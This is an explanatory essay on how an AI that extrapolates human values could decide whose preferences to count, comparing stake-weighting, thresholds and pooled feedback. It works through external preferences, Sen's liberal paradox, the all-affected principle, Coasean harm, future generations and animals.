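One might object that if we could measure stakes this well, we would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. An AI that modelled everyone's values would know both, so it could skip the vote and add up the benefits.

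A threshold is a cruder method, because it gives everyone above a line full weight and everyone below it none. It can go wrong when many people each lose a little. Suppose a town wants to expand its factory in two stages. Each stage would bring the town $100,000 and cost each of 20,000 people downwind $6, or $120,000 in total. If the AI ignores anyone with less than $10 at stake, it leaves out the people downwind and approves each stage in turn.

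If the AI considered both stages together, each person downwind would lose $12 and would be in the base. The total loss of $240,000 would exceed the town's gain of $200,000, so the AI would reject the plan. The result depends on whether someone presents the expansion as one decision or two. With stake-weighting, the AI would reject the plan either way.

Being in the base also doesn't guarantee a person any influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. Any two of those three can outvote the other two people, so her vote never changes the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and apply their principle to the weight of a person's vote, not to her chance of deciding the outcome.

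They measure a person's stake by her interests, and generally do not think that strong feelings alone entitle her to more power. A woman on another continent who passionately hated the park's design could count for a lot under CEV but for nothing under stake-weighting. Apart from cases like hers, the two methods should usually lead to similar decisions.

### Pooled feedback and limits on harm

AI developers already have to decide whose preferences to count. They often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare possible answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how such methods combine the preferences of people who disagree.

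They describe each option by its features and assume that a person's benefit is the sum of those features, each multiplied by how much she values it. A list of numbers, ψ, records how much of each feature a model's choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. If θₙ lists how much person *n* values each feature, her benefit is

*U*ₙ = θₙ · ψ.

Suppose an AI's choices deliver 3 extra units of shade and 1 extra unit of play space. A resident who values shade at 2 and play space at 5 gains 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. An outsider who values both at 0 gains 0. A developer seeking the largest total benefit multiplies each person's benefit by a weight and adds up the results, so the outsider adds nothing to the total whatever her weight.

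Pooled RLHF works differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a developer ignores who gave which answer, the trained model has the same average effect as one that follows a randomly chosen person's choice on each question. This holds if the training questions resemble the ones the model later faces. If people always choose the option they prefer, the strength of their preferences has no effect. In the park example, such a model would choose A 70 percent of the time if only residents gave feedback, and about 49 percent of the time if outsiders did too. The result therefore depends on who is asked, much as it does in an equal vote.

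In the worst case, following a random person's choices loses almost all of the possible benefit. This happens when a few people strongly want one thing and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, answers from language models, and accidents in which someone must die. On kidneys and food, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted.

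They also study a developer who maximizes total benefit but limits how much any person may lose. The solution is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise lose more than the limit. Without a limit, some of the 2,387 people in the language model data did worse than they would have under random choices. Limits prevented losses beyond the chosen level but reduced the average benefit, and most of that reduction came from protecting a few people.

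With limits of this kind, the size of the base matters even if strength counts, because each new person adds another limit. If nobody in the base may lose anything, one person who would lose a cent from the flood barrier could block it unless someone compensated her. A base of all living humans would contain many more such people than a base of those with a substantial stake.

### Errors and control over the list

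A smaller base can also protect against mistakes. In the earlier case, a tiny error about each of eight billion people kept the AI from building the barrier because the errors were all in the same direction. Independent errors are less dangerous because they mostly cancel out. If the AI's estimate for each person were typically off by $1, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, its total for humanity would typically be off by only about $90,000.

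Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict what humanity as a whole would want more reliably than what any one person would want. For example, it might be 99 percent sure that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposal. Errors about individuals cancel out less in small groups. If five neighbors with equal votes split three to two, a mistake about one of them can reverse the result. A spillover-sized base therefore helps most when the AI tends to make the same mistake about everyone, and can make things worse when its mistakes are large and random.

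People may also care who takes part in a decision, regardless of the result. The residents might object to a count that includes 10,000 strangers even if the strangers don't change the outcome, just as a town might resent a national vote on its park. Leaving the strangers out would respect the residents' wish to run their own affairs. But the AI would act on its estimate of what the residents would want, so they would not be running their affairs in the ordinary sense. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who acts for society becomes a dictator if he misjudges what people want or they change their minds. They think this danger is greatest when no democratic process can correct him.

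Choosing a new base for every decision also gives power to whoever draws up the list. In an equal vote on the park where 51 percent of the admitted outsiders lean toward B, A wins if the AI admits 3,000 of them and B wins if it admits 5,000. Someone who wanted B could get it by arguing for a slightly lower threshold for admitting outsiders. Yudkowsky warned AI builders against trying different ways of extrapolating people's values until they found one that suited them, which he called gerrymandering. With a universal base, they would settle the list once and have fewer opportunities to do this.

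Stake-weighting leaves less room for such manipulation than a threshold, since adding or removing people with tiny stakes rarely changes the result. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and limits in their methods would have a great deal of power, and do not try to determine who that should be.

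## Whether disapproval of how others live counts as a spillover

Suppose the town's flood barrier creates a small lake where the townspeople like to swim naked. The custom is worth 40 units to them. Ten million people elsewhere in the country will never visit the lake, but each dislikes the custom by 0.00001 units, for a total of 100. If a unit is worth $1,000, the swimming is worth $40,000 to the town, and each outsider would pay one cent to end it.

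An AI that added up everyone's values would forbid the swimming by 100 to 40, while one that consulted only the people whose own lives the swimming changes would allow it. Even if both had the same accurate model of every mind, they would differ over whether the outsiders' dislike is an effect of the swimming, as dirty water downstream would be, or only an opinion about it.

The outsiders have an external preference, a preference about how other people live regardless of any effect on their own lives. A woman who wants a clean river because she drinks from it has a personal preference. If she also wants strangers to pray more often, that preference is external.

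In the park example, measuring how much people care left the outsiders with almost no effect on the result, because they were on both sides and nearly canceled out. The people who dislike naked swimming are all on the same side, so the few cents each would pay add up. Admitting only people above a minimum stake would exclude them, but it would still admit a thousand devout outsiders who would each pay $500 for a ban. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about would also help the outsiders, since a ban prevents something.

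### Two men and a novel

External preferences cause problems even when nobody adds up any amounts, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to ban as obscene. Either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go to waste. Now suppose society leaves each man's own reading to him and also respects anything they both want:

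1. Whether the prude or nobody reads the book is the prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. Whether the lewd man or nobody reads it is the lewd man's business. He wants to read it, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather have the prude read it than the lewd man, so "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man".

Every outcome now ranks below another one, so society has no best choice.

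Sen proved that no method of social choice can meet three conditions at once. The method must work whatever preferences people have. It must rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first (the weak Pareto principle). And it must let at least two people each settle at least one choice between two options (Sen's "minimal liberalism").

The proof resembles the example. Suppose one person may settle the choice between *x* and *y*, and another may settle the choice between *z* and *w*. The first person ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person's choice puts *x* above *y*, and the second person's puts *z* above *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. The social ranking must therefore put *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*, which is a cycle. When the two pairs share an option,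 as in the novel example, the cycle is shorter.

Sen used only rankings, but adding made-up preference strengths illustrates what an AI might do. The table shows how much better or worse off each man thinks he would be than if nobody read the book.

| Who reads | Prude | Lewd man | Total | Total from each man's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | −4 | +10 | +6 | −4 |
| The lewd man | −10 | +6 | −4 | +6 |
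| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that counted every preference, including each man's preference about what the other reads, would make the prude read a book he doesn't want to read. If it ignored the men's preferences about each other's reading, it would give the book to the lewd man, although both men would be happier if the prude had it.

The theorem proves that a rule cannot both respect every unanimous wish and guarantee people a private choice, unless something restricts the wishes they may have. It does not prove that external preferences should count for nothing. The result matters for CEV, which relies on agreement, because people can agree about something that one of them would rather decide alone.

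Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, read Sen's cycles as signs that people's choices create difficulties for others. One of their solutions lets a person decide only if her choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on anyone else. This works well for factory smoke, but Sen's prude would say he is badly harmed by the lewd man's reading, so applying the rule requires first deciding whether disgust is a harm.

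Letting each town run its own affairs does not avoid the conflict, because communities face it just as individuals do. According to *Moral Federalism* (Janeba 2004), Sen extended his theorem in 1976 to "minimal federalism", a condition that roughly gives each group of people the right to decide one issue. This condition also conflicts with the Pareto principle if people may have any preferences at all.

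### Dworkin's case for leaving them out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that external preferences spoil the fairness of adding up what people want. The method seems fair because it counts each person equally. But suppose a city can afford either a swimming pool or a theater, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their wishes, it gives the swimmers the weight of their admirers' preferences as well as their own. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

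Conversely, people whom others despise get less because their neighbors think they deserve less. Dworkin saw individual rights as protection against decisions likely to depend on such preferences. On his view, the AI should count the 40 units that swimming is worth to the town and none of the 100 on the other side.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that nothing is counted twice, because the swimmer and his admirer have separate preferences and each counts once. If the city gives the admirer's preference no weight, that is hard to reconcile with treating him as an equal.

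The two kinds of preference are also hard to separate. Suppose an outsider disapproves of the naked swimmers so strongly that he loses sleep. The lost sleep affects his own life, even though his disapproval causes it. If the AI counts it, the most indignant people get back into the base, but if it doesn't, it ignores real suffering. Dworkin recognized that the two kinds are often mixed, as when a white student wants white classmates. The student wants something for himself, but only because he is prejudiced.

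Dworkin's rule would exclude kind wishes along with hostile ones. A reader commenting on the Arbital article points out that many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives, and that the former may matter most to an altruist. CEV relies on such wishes to protect animals, which are not in its base. According to the article, even a few people who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them. An AI that ignored external preferences would give those few people's opposition no weight.

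One could exclude only preferences that rest on the belief that some people matter less than others. This would exclude a racist's contempt but keep the concern of someone who wants to protect animals. It wouldn't settle the lake case, since a person can consider the swimmers her equals and still object to their swimming naked.

### Moral concern across borders

Economists have modeled disapproval as a spillover that doesn't weaken with distance. In Janeba's model, a country has two regions and people can live in either. The law sets a limit between 0, a complete ban, and 1, complete freedom, on something such as assisted suicide. There are three groups:

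- Conservatives never do it. Each loses γ for every person who does it without restriction, wherever that person lives.
- Liberals do it as far as the law allows. A ban costs each of them α for her own lost freedom and β for every other liberal under the ban.
- Libertarians don't do it either, but each loses δ for every liberal under a ban.

These names describe attitudes to one issue, not political parties. On gun control, Janeba points out, people on the left would be the "conservatives".

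If liberals and libertarians outnumber conservatives, each person is as well off under regional voting as under a national vote. A national vote allows the practice everywhere. Under regional voting, the conservatives can live in their own region and ban it there, but the liberals continue it in the other region and the conservatives mind just as much.

If conservatives are the majority, a national vote produces a ban, whereas regional voting lets the liberals live under their own law if people sort themselves by region. Let *C*, *L* and *T* be the numbers of conservatives, liberals and libertarians. A national ban causes a smaller total loss than regional choice if

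*C*γ > α + β(*L* − 1) + *T*δ.

The left side is the conservatives' combined loss from one liberal's freedom. The right side is the loss to her, the other liberals and the libertarians from restricting her. Janeba treats this as the choice people would make if they knew how many belonged to each group but not which group they would be in.

Suppose there are 60 conservatives, 30 liberals and 10 libertarians, with α = 10, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The right side is 10 + 2.9 + 2 = 14.9. If γ is 0.2, the left side is 12 and regional choice is better. If γ is 0.3, the left side is 18 and the ban is better.

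The conservatives can also use the national government to limit the practice in the liberal region without banning it. Janeba calls this moral federalism. In his model, the national limit is a compromise between what the national majority wants and what the regions want on average. With equal weights, the limit in the example is 0.25. With γ at 0.2, each conservative gains 4.5, or 270 in total, but the liberals and libertarians together lose about 335. Janeba proves that this compromise improves total welfare only when a complete ban would improve it too.

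Janeba also finds that each conservative gains more when the conservative majority is small, because there are more liberals to restrict. With 51 conservatives and 39 liberals, each conservative's gain rises from 4.5 to 5.85. He considers this consistent with the Bush administration's attempts, after its narrow victory in 2000, to overrule Oregon on assisted suicide and California on medical marijuana. He doesn't test the prediction against other governments.

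A voter's support for national power can therefore depend on what other places would do without it. Janeba credits Susan Rose-Ackerman with showing in 1981 that some voters may welcome national intervention only if local governments exist.

Grants and payments between governments, which can correct ordinary spillovers, work badly here. Janeba thinks it is probably impossible to compensate people for their moral distress, because they feel such large losses and because a government can't tell who is really suffering. An AI with accurate models of people's minds could tell who is suffering, but it would still have to decide whether the town owes them anything.

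In his model, Janeba adds disapproval of how others live to the other losses at full weight, without asking whether it should count. He also considers the possibility that people mind a practice more when they live near it. In that case separation helps, because conservatives who live apart from liberals suffer only the smaller loss of knowing that it goes on elsewhere.

His libertarians also show that external preferences can favor freedom. Suppose another seven million outsiders would each pay a cent to let the town live as it likes. Support for the swimming then rises from 40 units to 110, which exceeds the 100 units against it, so the AI allows it.

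### Slavery and the states of 1800

If disapproval counts as a spillover, nearly every choice affects the whole world, because somebody far away objects to eating pork, cremating the dead, dancing in public or letting women drive. An AI that sized its extrapolation base by spillovers would have to include all these people, and would use almost the same universal base for every decision.

If disapproval never counts, the rule has a much worse result, because it could leave slavery to the white voters of each state. Yudkowsky imagined Americans from 1800 seeing the United States of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others might be horrified that federal law had imposed "a few whites' personal opinions" about whether Black people were people, instead of letting the white voters of each state decide.

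Yudkowsky was discussing whether the past should have a veto over the future, but the complaint he describes is also an argument for local choice. Suppose a woman in Massachusetts objected to slavery in Georgia, though it might have made no difference to her own life. Her objection was an external preference, so a rule that ignores such preferences would ignore it, just as it would ignore a stranger's dislike of naked swimming.

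Ignoring such disapproval can still help keep the peace. Calabresi and Fish argue in *Federalism and Moral Disagreement* that states with deep moral differences form federations so that they can trade or defend themselves together without living under laws their citizens find immoral. These arrangements are often unstable because one part of the union may try to impose its morals on the rest, which can lead to conflict or secession, especially if the central government is weak. A town that disliked the decisions of a very powerful AI might not be able to secede.

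### Whether reflection would remove intolerance

An AI that idealizes people's values might not face much intolerance. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motive is kindness. If he could see a record of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes and would change his mind.

Yudkowsky also expected hatreds to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. He compared love to photons, which can all share one state, as they do in a laser, and hatred to electrons, no two of which can share the same state.

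This works for enemies who hate each other, but not for a small group that everyone dislikes, because the dislike is all on one side. To save the naked swimming, reflection would have to remove more than 60 percent of the outsiders' dislike. If all eight billion people disliked it by one cent each, reflection would have to remove more than 99.95 percent.

Some disapproval also comes from sincere belief and may survive any amount of reflection. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. Relying on this is a problem for Philip Pettit's view that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that someone who holds this view cannot easily escape Sen's paradox by assuming away awkward preferences, since the swimmers would then be free only because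 everyone else had turned out to be tolerant.

Reflection might also fail to make people care about slavery's victims. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 percent of people might be kind, even after extrapolation. The rest might support a rule that anyone with a computer may do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. He called this a real possibility but declined to adjust CEV to rule it out, because he thought tampering with it would be dangerous.

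### Counting the victims

The simplest reply to the slavery case is that slavery in Georgia affected enslaved people most, so a base sized by its effects would include them. Letting only white residents decide would exclude the people most affected, like letting only the town decide on embankments that flood the city.

Suppose a state has 60,000 free people and 40,000 enslaved people. Each free person gains 10 from slavery, and each enslaved person loses 100. If everyone has an equal vote, slavery wins by 60,000 to 40,000. If the AI instead counts how much each person has at stake, slavery loses by 4 million to 600,000, even if the AI ignores the disapproval of people in other states, such as Massachusetts.

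This reply is weaker when there are few victims. If a town of 20,000 enslaves one man and each resident gains 10, the total gain is 200,000. The AI would allow it unless he loses more than that. Appalled outsiders might change the result, but only if the AI counted their external preferences.

The AI also has to recognize the victims as people who count. Americans disagreed about this in 1800, and similar disputes about animals and future people affect who belongs in a footprint today. In Yudkowsky's computer example, the victims don't exist when the AI decides. If nobody's disapproval counts, the only person with a stake is the computer's owner. The kind 20 percent might lose under a universal base too, but the AI would at least consider their objection.

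### A fixed list of rights

The AI's builders could write down a few rights that protect everyone and leave all other matters to the people affected. One right might forbid slavery anywhere, so that banning it wouldn't depend on outsiders' views. Another might let people live as they please if they don't harm others, so that outsiders couldn't restrict them merely out of disapproval.

Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into an AI. He guessed that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. When a correspondent worried that CEV left fundamental rights to a majority, he replied that an AI can only find out what those rights are by asking people. He also asked whether the correspondent would want a small minority to have power over him because of a right that only that minority believed in.

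Slavery continued in the United States for more than 70 years after the Bill of Rights was adopted in 1791. In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court used the Bill's protection of property to defend slaveholders. A list of rights can also be too vague to settle a dispute. Opponents of abortion claim a right to life, and supporters claim a right to choose. In a right to live without harming others, "harm" could include the distress of the man who loses sleep over the lake.

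Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. If the AI's builders decide, they impose their own morals on everyone else. If everyone's idealized values determine it, the people who dislike naked swimming will have a say, and they may want the list to include a right to live in a decent country.

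## How the reach of a choice would be measured

Even if an AI's builders told it to ignore disapproval of how other people live, it would still have to work out whom each choice affects and by how much. For the flood barrier, hydrologists can only predict where the water will go under a given plan. Someone has to tell them which plans to compare, which changes in people's lives matter and what to compare those changes with.

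### The list of options

Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy assume a government rules a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. The all-affected principle starts instead from the people a decision affects. Philosophers who tried to state the principle exactly ran into a difficulty that an AI would also face.

If votes go to the people a decision actually affects, nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over. The best-known account of this problem is by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in a 2007 article that Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains and criticizes. Suppose a council can pay for one new bus route, along either Hill Street or Mill Street. If it chooses Hill Street, only the lives of people on Hill Street change, so they alone should have decided. The same applies to the people on Mill Street if the council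 chooses their street.

The obvious repair is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, so that both streets vote. The council's options also included spending the money on a school nurse or sending it abroad for vaccines. Any dollar or hour could have gone to another use, so almost everyone in the world has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepted this result and wrote that, in principle, nearly every person alive should be able to vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

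Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, responds to critics who worry that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for each decision. He says that on his broad reading it wouldn't, because nearly everyone belongs in every electorate. Sizing the base to a choice's spillovers does give each decision a different electorate, but if Goodin is right, the reasoning for doing so supports a universal base instead.

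Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but he takes it as a reason to doubt the principle. People liked the principle because it seemed to show where to draw boundaries, and on this reading there are none to draw. Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical and suggests looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that the principle doesn't define what counts as close. If the whole world can't vote on a village's bus route, it doesn't follow that the whole country should, since a national vote may be a bad idea for the same reasons. This reply is weaker if an AI can model eight billion people, because the ideal would then be within reach.

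One way to keep the base small is to weight each option by how likely it is. Angell and Huseby note that any full version of the principle has to say whether it covers people who are actually, probably or possibly affected. Suppose spending the council's money on vaccines for a village abroad would be worth $5 million to the village, but the chance that the council would do so is only one in a million. The village's expected stake is $5, so it has almost no influence.

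However, the village's stake is tiny only because the council never thinks of helping it. An AI that measured stakes this way would favor whoever already benefits from the council's habits. The method would also be circular if the AI chose among the options itself, because the chance of sending the money abroad would depend on whether the AI consulted the village, and the AI would consult the village only if that chance were high enough.

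Goodin's later and less sweeping proposal, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, has several tiers of government rather than a world vote on everything. Local voters decide local matters, and a higher tier, in which outsiders also vote, handles decisions that affect people across borders. He would give each person one vote at every tier, as long as that tier deals with many subjects, because people with little at stake in one subject will usually have more at stake in another. In a body with a single task, such as a water board, the stakes may not even out, and votes might have to be weighted by stake. An AI that drew a new base for every choice would have a particular need for this weighting, because each base would decide only one matter.

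Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm. People with nothing at stake will vote at random, he says, so their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that real people vote from prejudice, trivial interests and mistakes. If a decision affected 1,000 people and a million unaffected people could also vote on it, the 1,000 would govern themselves only if the million happened to let them.

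Goodin's argument fails even if the million do vote at random. A million random votes leave one side ahead by about 800 on average. If the 1,000 split 600 to 400, their majority is 200, and the random votes would reverse the result about 42 percent of the time. An AI could avoid this by counting indifferent people as zero, as in the park example.

### What counts as an effect

Suppose a museum wants to display a living man's old love letters without his name. He will never find out, and nobody will recognize him. The display doesn't affect him if an effect means a change in his experience, but he may have a large stake if it means anything he would object to if he knew.

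An AI that follows idealized values would normally consult them to settle a disputed question like this. But it can't do that until it knows whose values to idealize, which depends on the answer to the question.

The AI could idealize each person separately and let his own values determine what affects him. The man would mind, so he has a stake. But by the same test, naked swimming affects every distant stranger who minds it. Lagerspetz compares this to a long-standing problem with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. The principle needs a definition of harm that leaves out trivial complaints and meddling, without letting some authority decide what is good for people regardless of what they think.

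*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* proposes a narrower test, which counts effects on a person's "essential interests in self-development and self-determination". This test would probably include a farmer who would lose his livelihood and exclude someone who dislikes the color of a park bench. How it applies to the love letters is less clear, since control over one's private life could be part of self-determination. The AI's builders would also have to choose this test before the AI had consulted anyone's idealized values.

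Another approach is to start with a rough base, ask its members what counts as an effect, redraw the base to match their answer and repeat until it stops changing. But the final base can depend on the first one. Suppose 100 monks and 60 farmers live in a valley, and the farmers want to run a noisy mill on holy days. The monks can't hear the mill from their cells, but they care about keeping those days silent. If the AI starts with everyone, the monks, who are the majority, decide that breaking the silence counts as an effect, so they stay in the base. If it starts with only the farmers, they decide that it doesn't, so the monks stay out. In both cases the first round leaves the base unchanged, so the process ends there.

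Writers also disagree about whether benefits count. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* attributes to Whelan and Saunders the view that only burdens give someone a claim to be included. Lagerspetz treats this view as obvious. Olson's fiscal equivalence also includes the people who benefit. In the flood barrier example, if only burdens count, the city downstream seems to have no claim, because the barrier only benefits it. The city could answer that a low barrier leaves its streets under water. Whether that is a burden or a missing benefit depends on what one compares it with.

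### Whether the factory harms the laundry

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) is the article behind the idea that voluntary agreements can deal with spillovers. It begins with the question of which party should be allowed to harm the other. Economists had usually asked how to restrain a person who harms another, and Coase thought this overlooked half the problem. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner.

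The example comes from an English court case. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) revisits Brian Simpson's 1996 criticism of how Coase handled the law. The point that harm runs both ways doesn't depend on the details of that case.

Coase uses the example of cattle that stray onto a farmer's land to show what legal rights change. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give the steer up, so he still forgoes $3 by keeping it. Coase concludes that if bargaining costs nothing, the rancher will keep the same number of cattle under either law. But the law determines who pays whom, and the two can't bargain until they know who has which right.

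Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the sheets at a laundry. Being able to make smoke is worth 100 to the factory, and clean air is worth 60 to the laundry. Suppose also that an AI consults only those who would lose something they already have a right to.

| Who has the right | Starting point | Who loses if things change | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laundry, to clean air | No smoke | The laundry loses 60 | No smoke |
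| The factory, to make smoke | Smoke | The factory loses 100 | Smoke |

The AI consults one business in each case, and that business keeps the right it already had, so measuring effects has added nothing to the law.

The best reply is to compare the options with each other instead of with a starting point, which is how Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a person's stake. The difference between smoke and no smoke is 100 for the factory and 60 for the laundry, whichever of them has the right, so both belong in the base and the smoke is worth allowing. The same method settles the dispute about the city. Its stake is the difference between a high barrier and a low one, and nobody has to decide whether that difference is a burden or a benefit.

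Rights can still affect the result if the AI measures stakes in money. If the owner of the laundry has only $20 to spare, she can't offer more than that for clean air. But if she already has a right to clean air, she might demand $120 to give it up. If smoke is worth $100 to the factory, the factory's stake is larger than hers by the first measure but smaller by the second. To avoid this, the AI would have to compare how well off each option leaves people, which is harder than comparing what they would pay.

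### Refusing to share

Comparing options directly can lead to redistribution that many people would reject. Suppose a woman has $1 million in the bank and could either keep it or give $1,000 to each of a thousand poor families. If we start from what she owns, keeping the money changes nothing for anyone else, but if we compare the two options, every family has $1,000 at stake. The families would then belong in the base, and since $1,000 does more for a poor family than for a millionaire, they would probably get the money. An AI that applied this rule to every bank account would redistribute a large part of the world's wealth.

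To treat the woman's refusal to give differently from a river authority's refusal to repair the barrier, the AI needs a view about what people owe one another before it measures anything. A strictly causal reading separates not giving from taking because, as Lagerspetz notes, standard accounts of causation don't treat non-events, including decisions not to act, as causes. But on that reading neither refusal affects anybody, even if the city floods because the barrier wasn't repaired. Most people would say that the authority's refusal affects the city, because repairing the barrier is its job.

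The problem is greater for a very capable AI than for a person, because the AI could help many more people in many more ways. If its builders compared each choice with what would happen if the AI did nothing, a footprint would never include people the AI merely failed to help. Comparing each choice with the best thing the AI could have done for each person would instead put nearly everyone in every footprint.

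The builders could take existing law as the starting point, including its rules about property and public duties. This would give sensible answers about factories and barriers. But it would also protect property and borders gained through conquest or theft, and the AI could not consult the people who lost them. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle can't supply a starting point that is independent of institutions, and the same seems true of a spillover-sized base.

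### A thousand small choices

The footprint depends on where one choice ends and the next begins, even once the options and the baseline are settled. The example of the factory that expanded in two stages shows that a threshold can miss people who lose a little each time. With more stages, the damage can grow very large.

Suppose an AI faces 1,000 choices. Each would give a town 500 units and take 0.001 units from each of a million outsiders. In each choice, the AI leaves out anyone with less than 0.01 units at stake, so it never consults the outsiders, and it approves all 1,000. The town gains 500,000 units. Each outsider loses 1 unit, a hundred times the threshold, and together they lose a million.

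Stake-weighting works well here. The outsiders lose 1,000 units in total from each choice and the town gains 500, so the AI would reject every one. Under the rule that Angell and Huseby defend in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, the weight of a person's vote depends only on how much that particular decision affects her, not on her voting weight in other decisions.

But weighing each decision alone goes wrong when effects don't add up. Suppose a lake can absorb the waste from 900 houses, but 1,200 drain into it and the lake is dead. Connecting any single house to a sewer wouldn't revive it, so the people who used to swim there have no stake in that choice. They would gain a great deal if 300 houses were connected together, but an AI that considered one house at a time would never find a reason to connect any of them.

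Considering choices together solves this problem but can let a harmful choice through when it is packaged with a beneficial one. Suppose a new factory would bring its owner a gain of 2,000 units and its neighbors a loss of 5,000. The AI would reject it. Suppose the owner then packages it with a tax cut worth 0.01 units to each of a million people, or 10,000 in total. The package has gains of 12,000 and losses of 5,000, so the AI would approve all of it, including the factory.

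The AI could compare every combination and find that the tax cut without the factory is best. That is easy with two proposals, which have four combinations, but a thousand yes-or-no proposals have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. In practice someone would have to decide which choices belong together, and that decision would change who gets a say.

A simpler protection against splitting is to keep a running total of each person's losses and admit her when it passes the threshold. In the example with 1,000 choices, the outsiders would enter at the eleventh choice and block it and the rest. They would already have lost 10,000 units from the first ten, while the town gained 5,000. This limits the damage without requiring the AI to compare every combination, but it doesn't help with the lake.

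### People who don't exist yet

A flood barrier might last a hundred years, and most of the people it protects by the end will have been born after construction begins. Elections leave these people out. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, calls this a "presentist bias", since future generations will bear the costs of many decisions made today.

Goodin thinks the all-affected principle should cover the interests of future people. They can't vote, so he suggests that guardians look after their interests, as parents do for young children. Lagerspetz doesn't regard this as participation, because unborn people can't authorize anyone to speak for them, though he allows that it might lead to better decisions. Whether guardianship is participation matters less for an AI that counts modelled values, since nobody in its base casts a vote.

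Including future people still raises a problem. A high barrier may encourage families to settle on the land it protects, and some children will exist only because their parents met there. The AI can't measure such a child's stake by comparing how she would fare under two options if she exists under only one of them.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret considers two ways for an AI to include future beings among those whose values it follows. Moret rejects the first, counting everyone the AI expects to exist after it acts, because the AI could then create huge numbers of digital minds that are easy to please. Ten billion minds that want only to keep a certain light switched on would outnumber living humans, and the AI could satisfy most of the beings it counts by leaving the light on.

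Moret proposes that the AI follow the idealized values of whoever exists at each moment and add new beings to that base when they come into existence. The beings already in the base would know this, so they would have a reason not to let the AI create many such minds.

Moret's rule works best for harms that the AI can stop. If the AI's actions led to new creatures that suffered, those creatures would enter the base and the AI would act to relieve them. The rule works less well for a barrier. In the earlier example, a fourth meter would cost 25 and be worth 10 to the town and 10 to the city, so the two communities should stop at three. If people born later would value that meter at another 15, it would be worth building. But they would enter the base only after the AI had chosen the height, when adding a meter might cost far more than 25.

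Living people may want to protect future residents, and CEV would count that wish. But a wish about how other people will live is an external preference. An AI that ignored such preferences and considered only existing people's wishes would give future residents no weight.

### Animals

Animals are in a similar position. If the barrier stops fish from reaching the streams where they breed, it affects them more than most people in the city. CEV leaves animals out, and Arbital gives reasons for excluding even mammals, but with the expectation that humans who care about animals will protect them. Excluding animals is harder with a spillover-sized base, because it is meant to include whoever a choice affects.

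Moret argues for including all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. He compares CEV with two versions that almost everyone would reject, one that idealizes only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI and one that idealizes only men's values. The people left out might still do well, but only if those included cared enough about them after reflection. Moret thinks animals would be in a worse position under CEV than women would be under the men's version, since people already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for the pleasure of eating them. In the worst case, humans might spread wild animals to other planets, or simulate minds that suffer, on a scale far beyond anything on Earth.

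Moret considers this a very strong reason to include animals, but not necessarily a decisive one. It is also unclear what including them would involve, and Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's idealized values would be.

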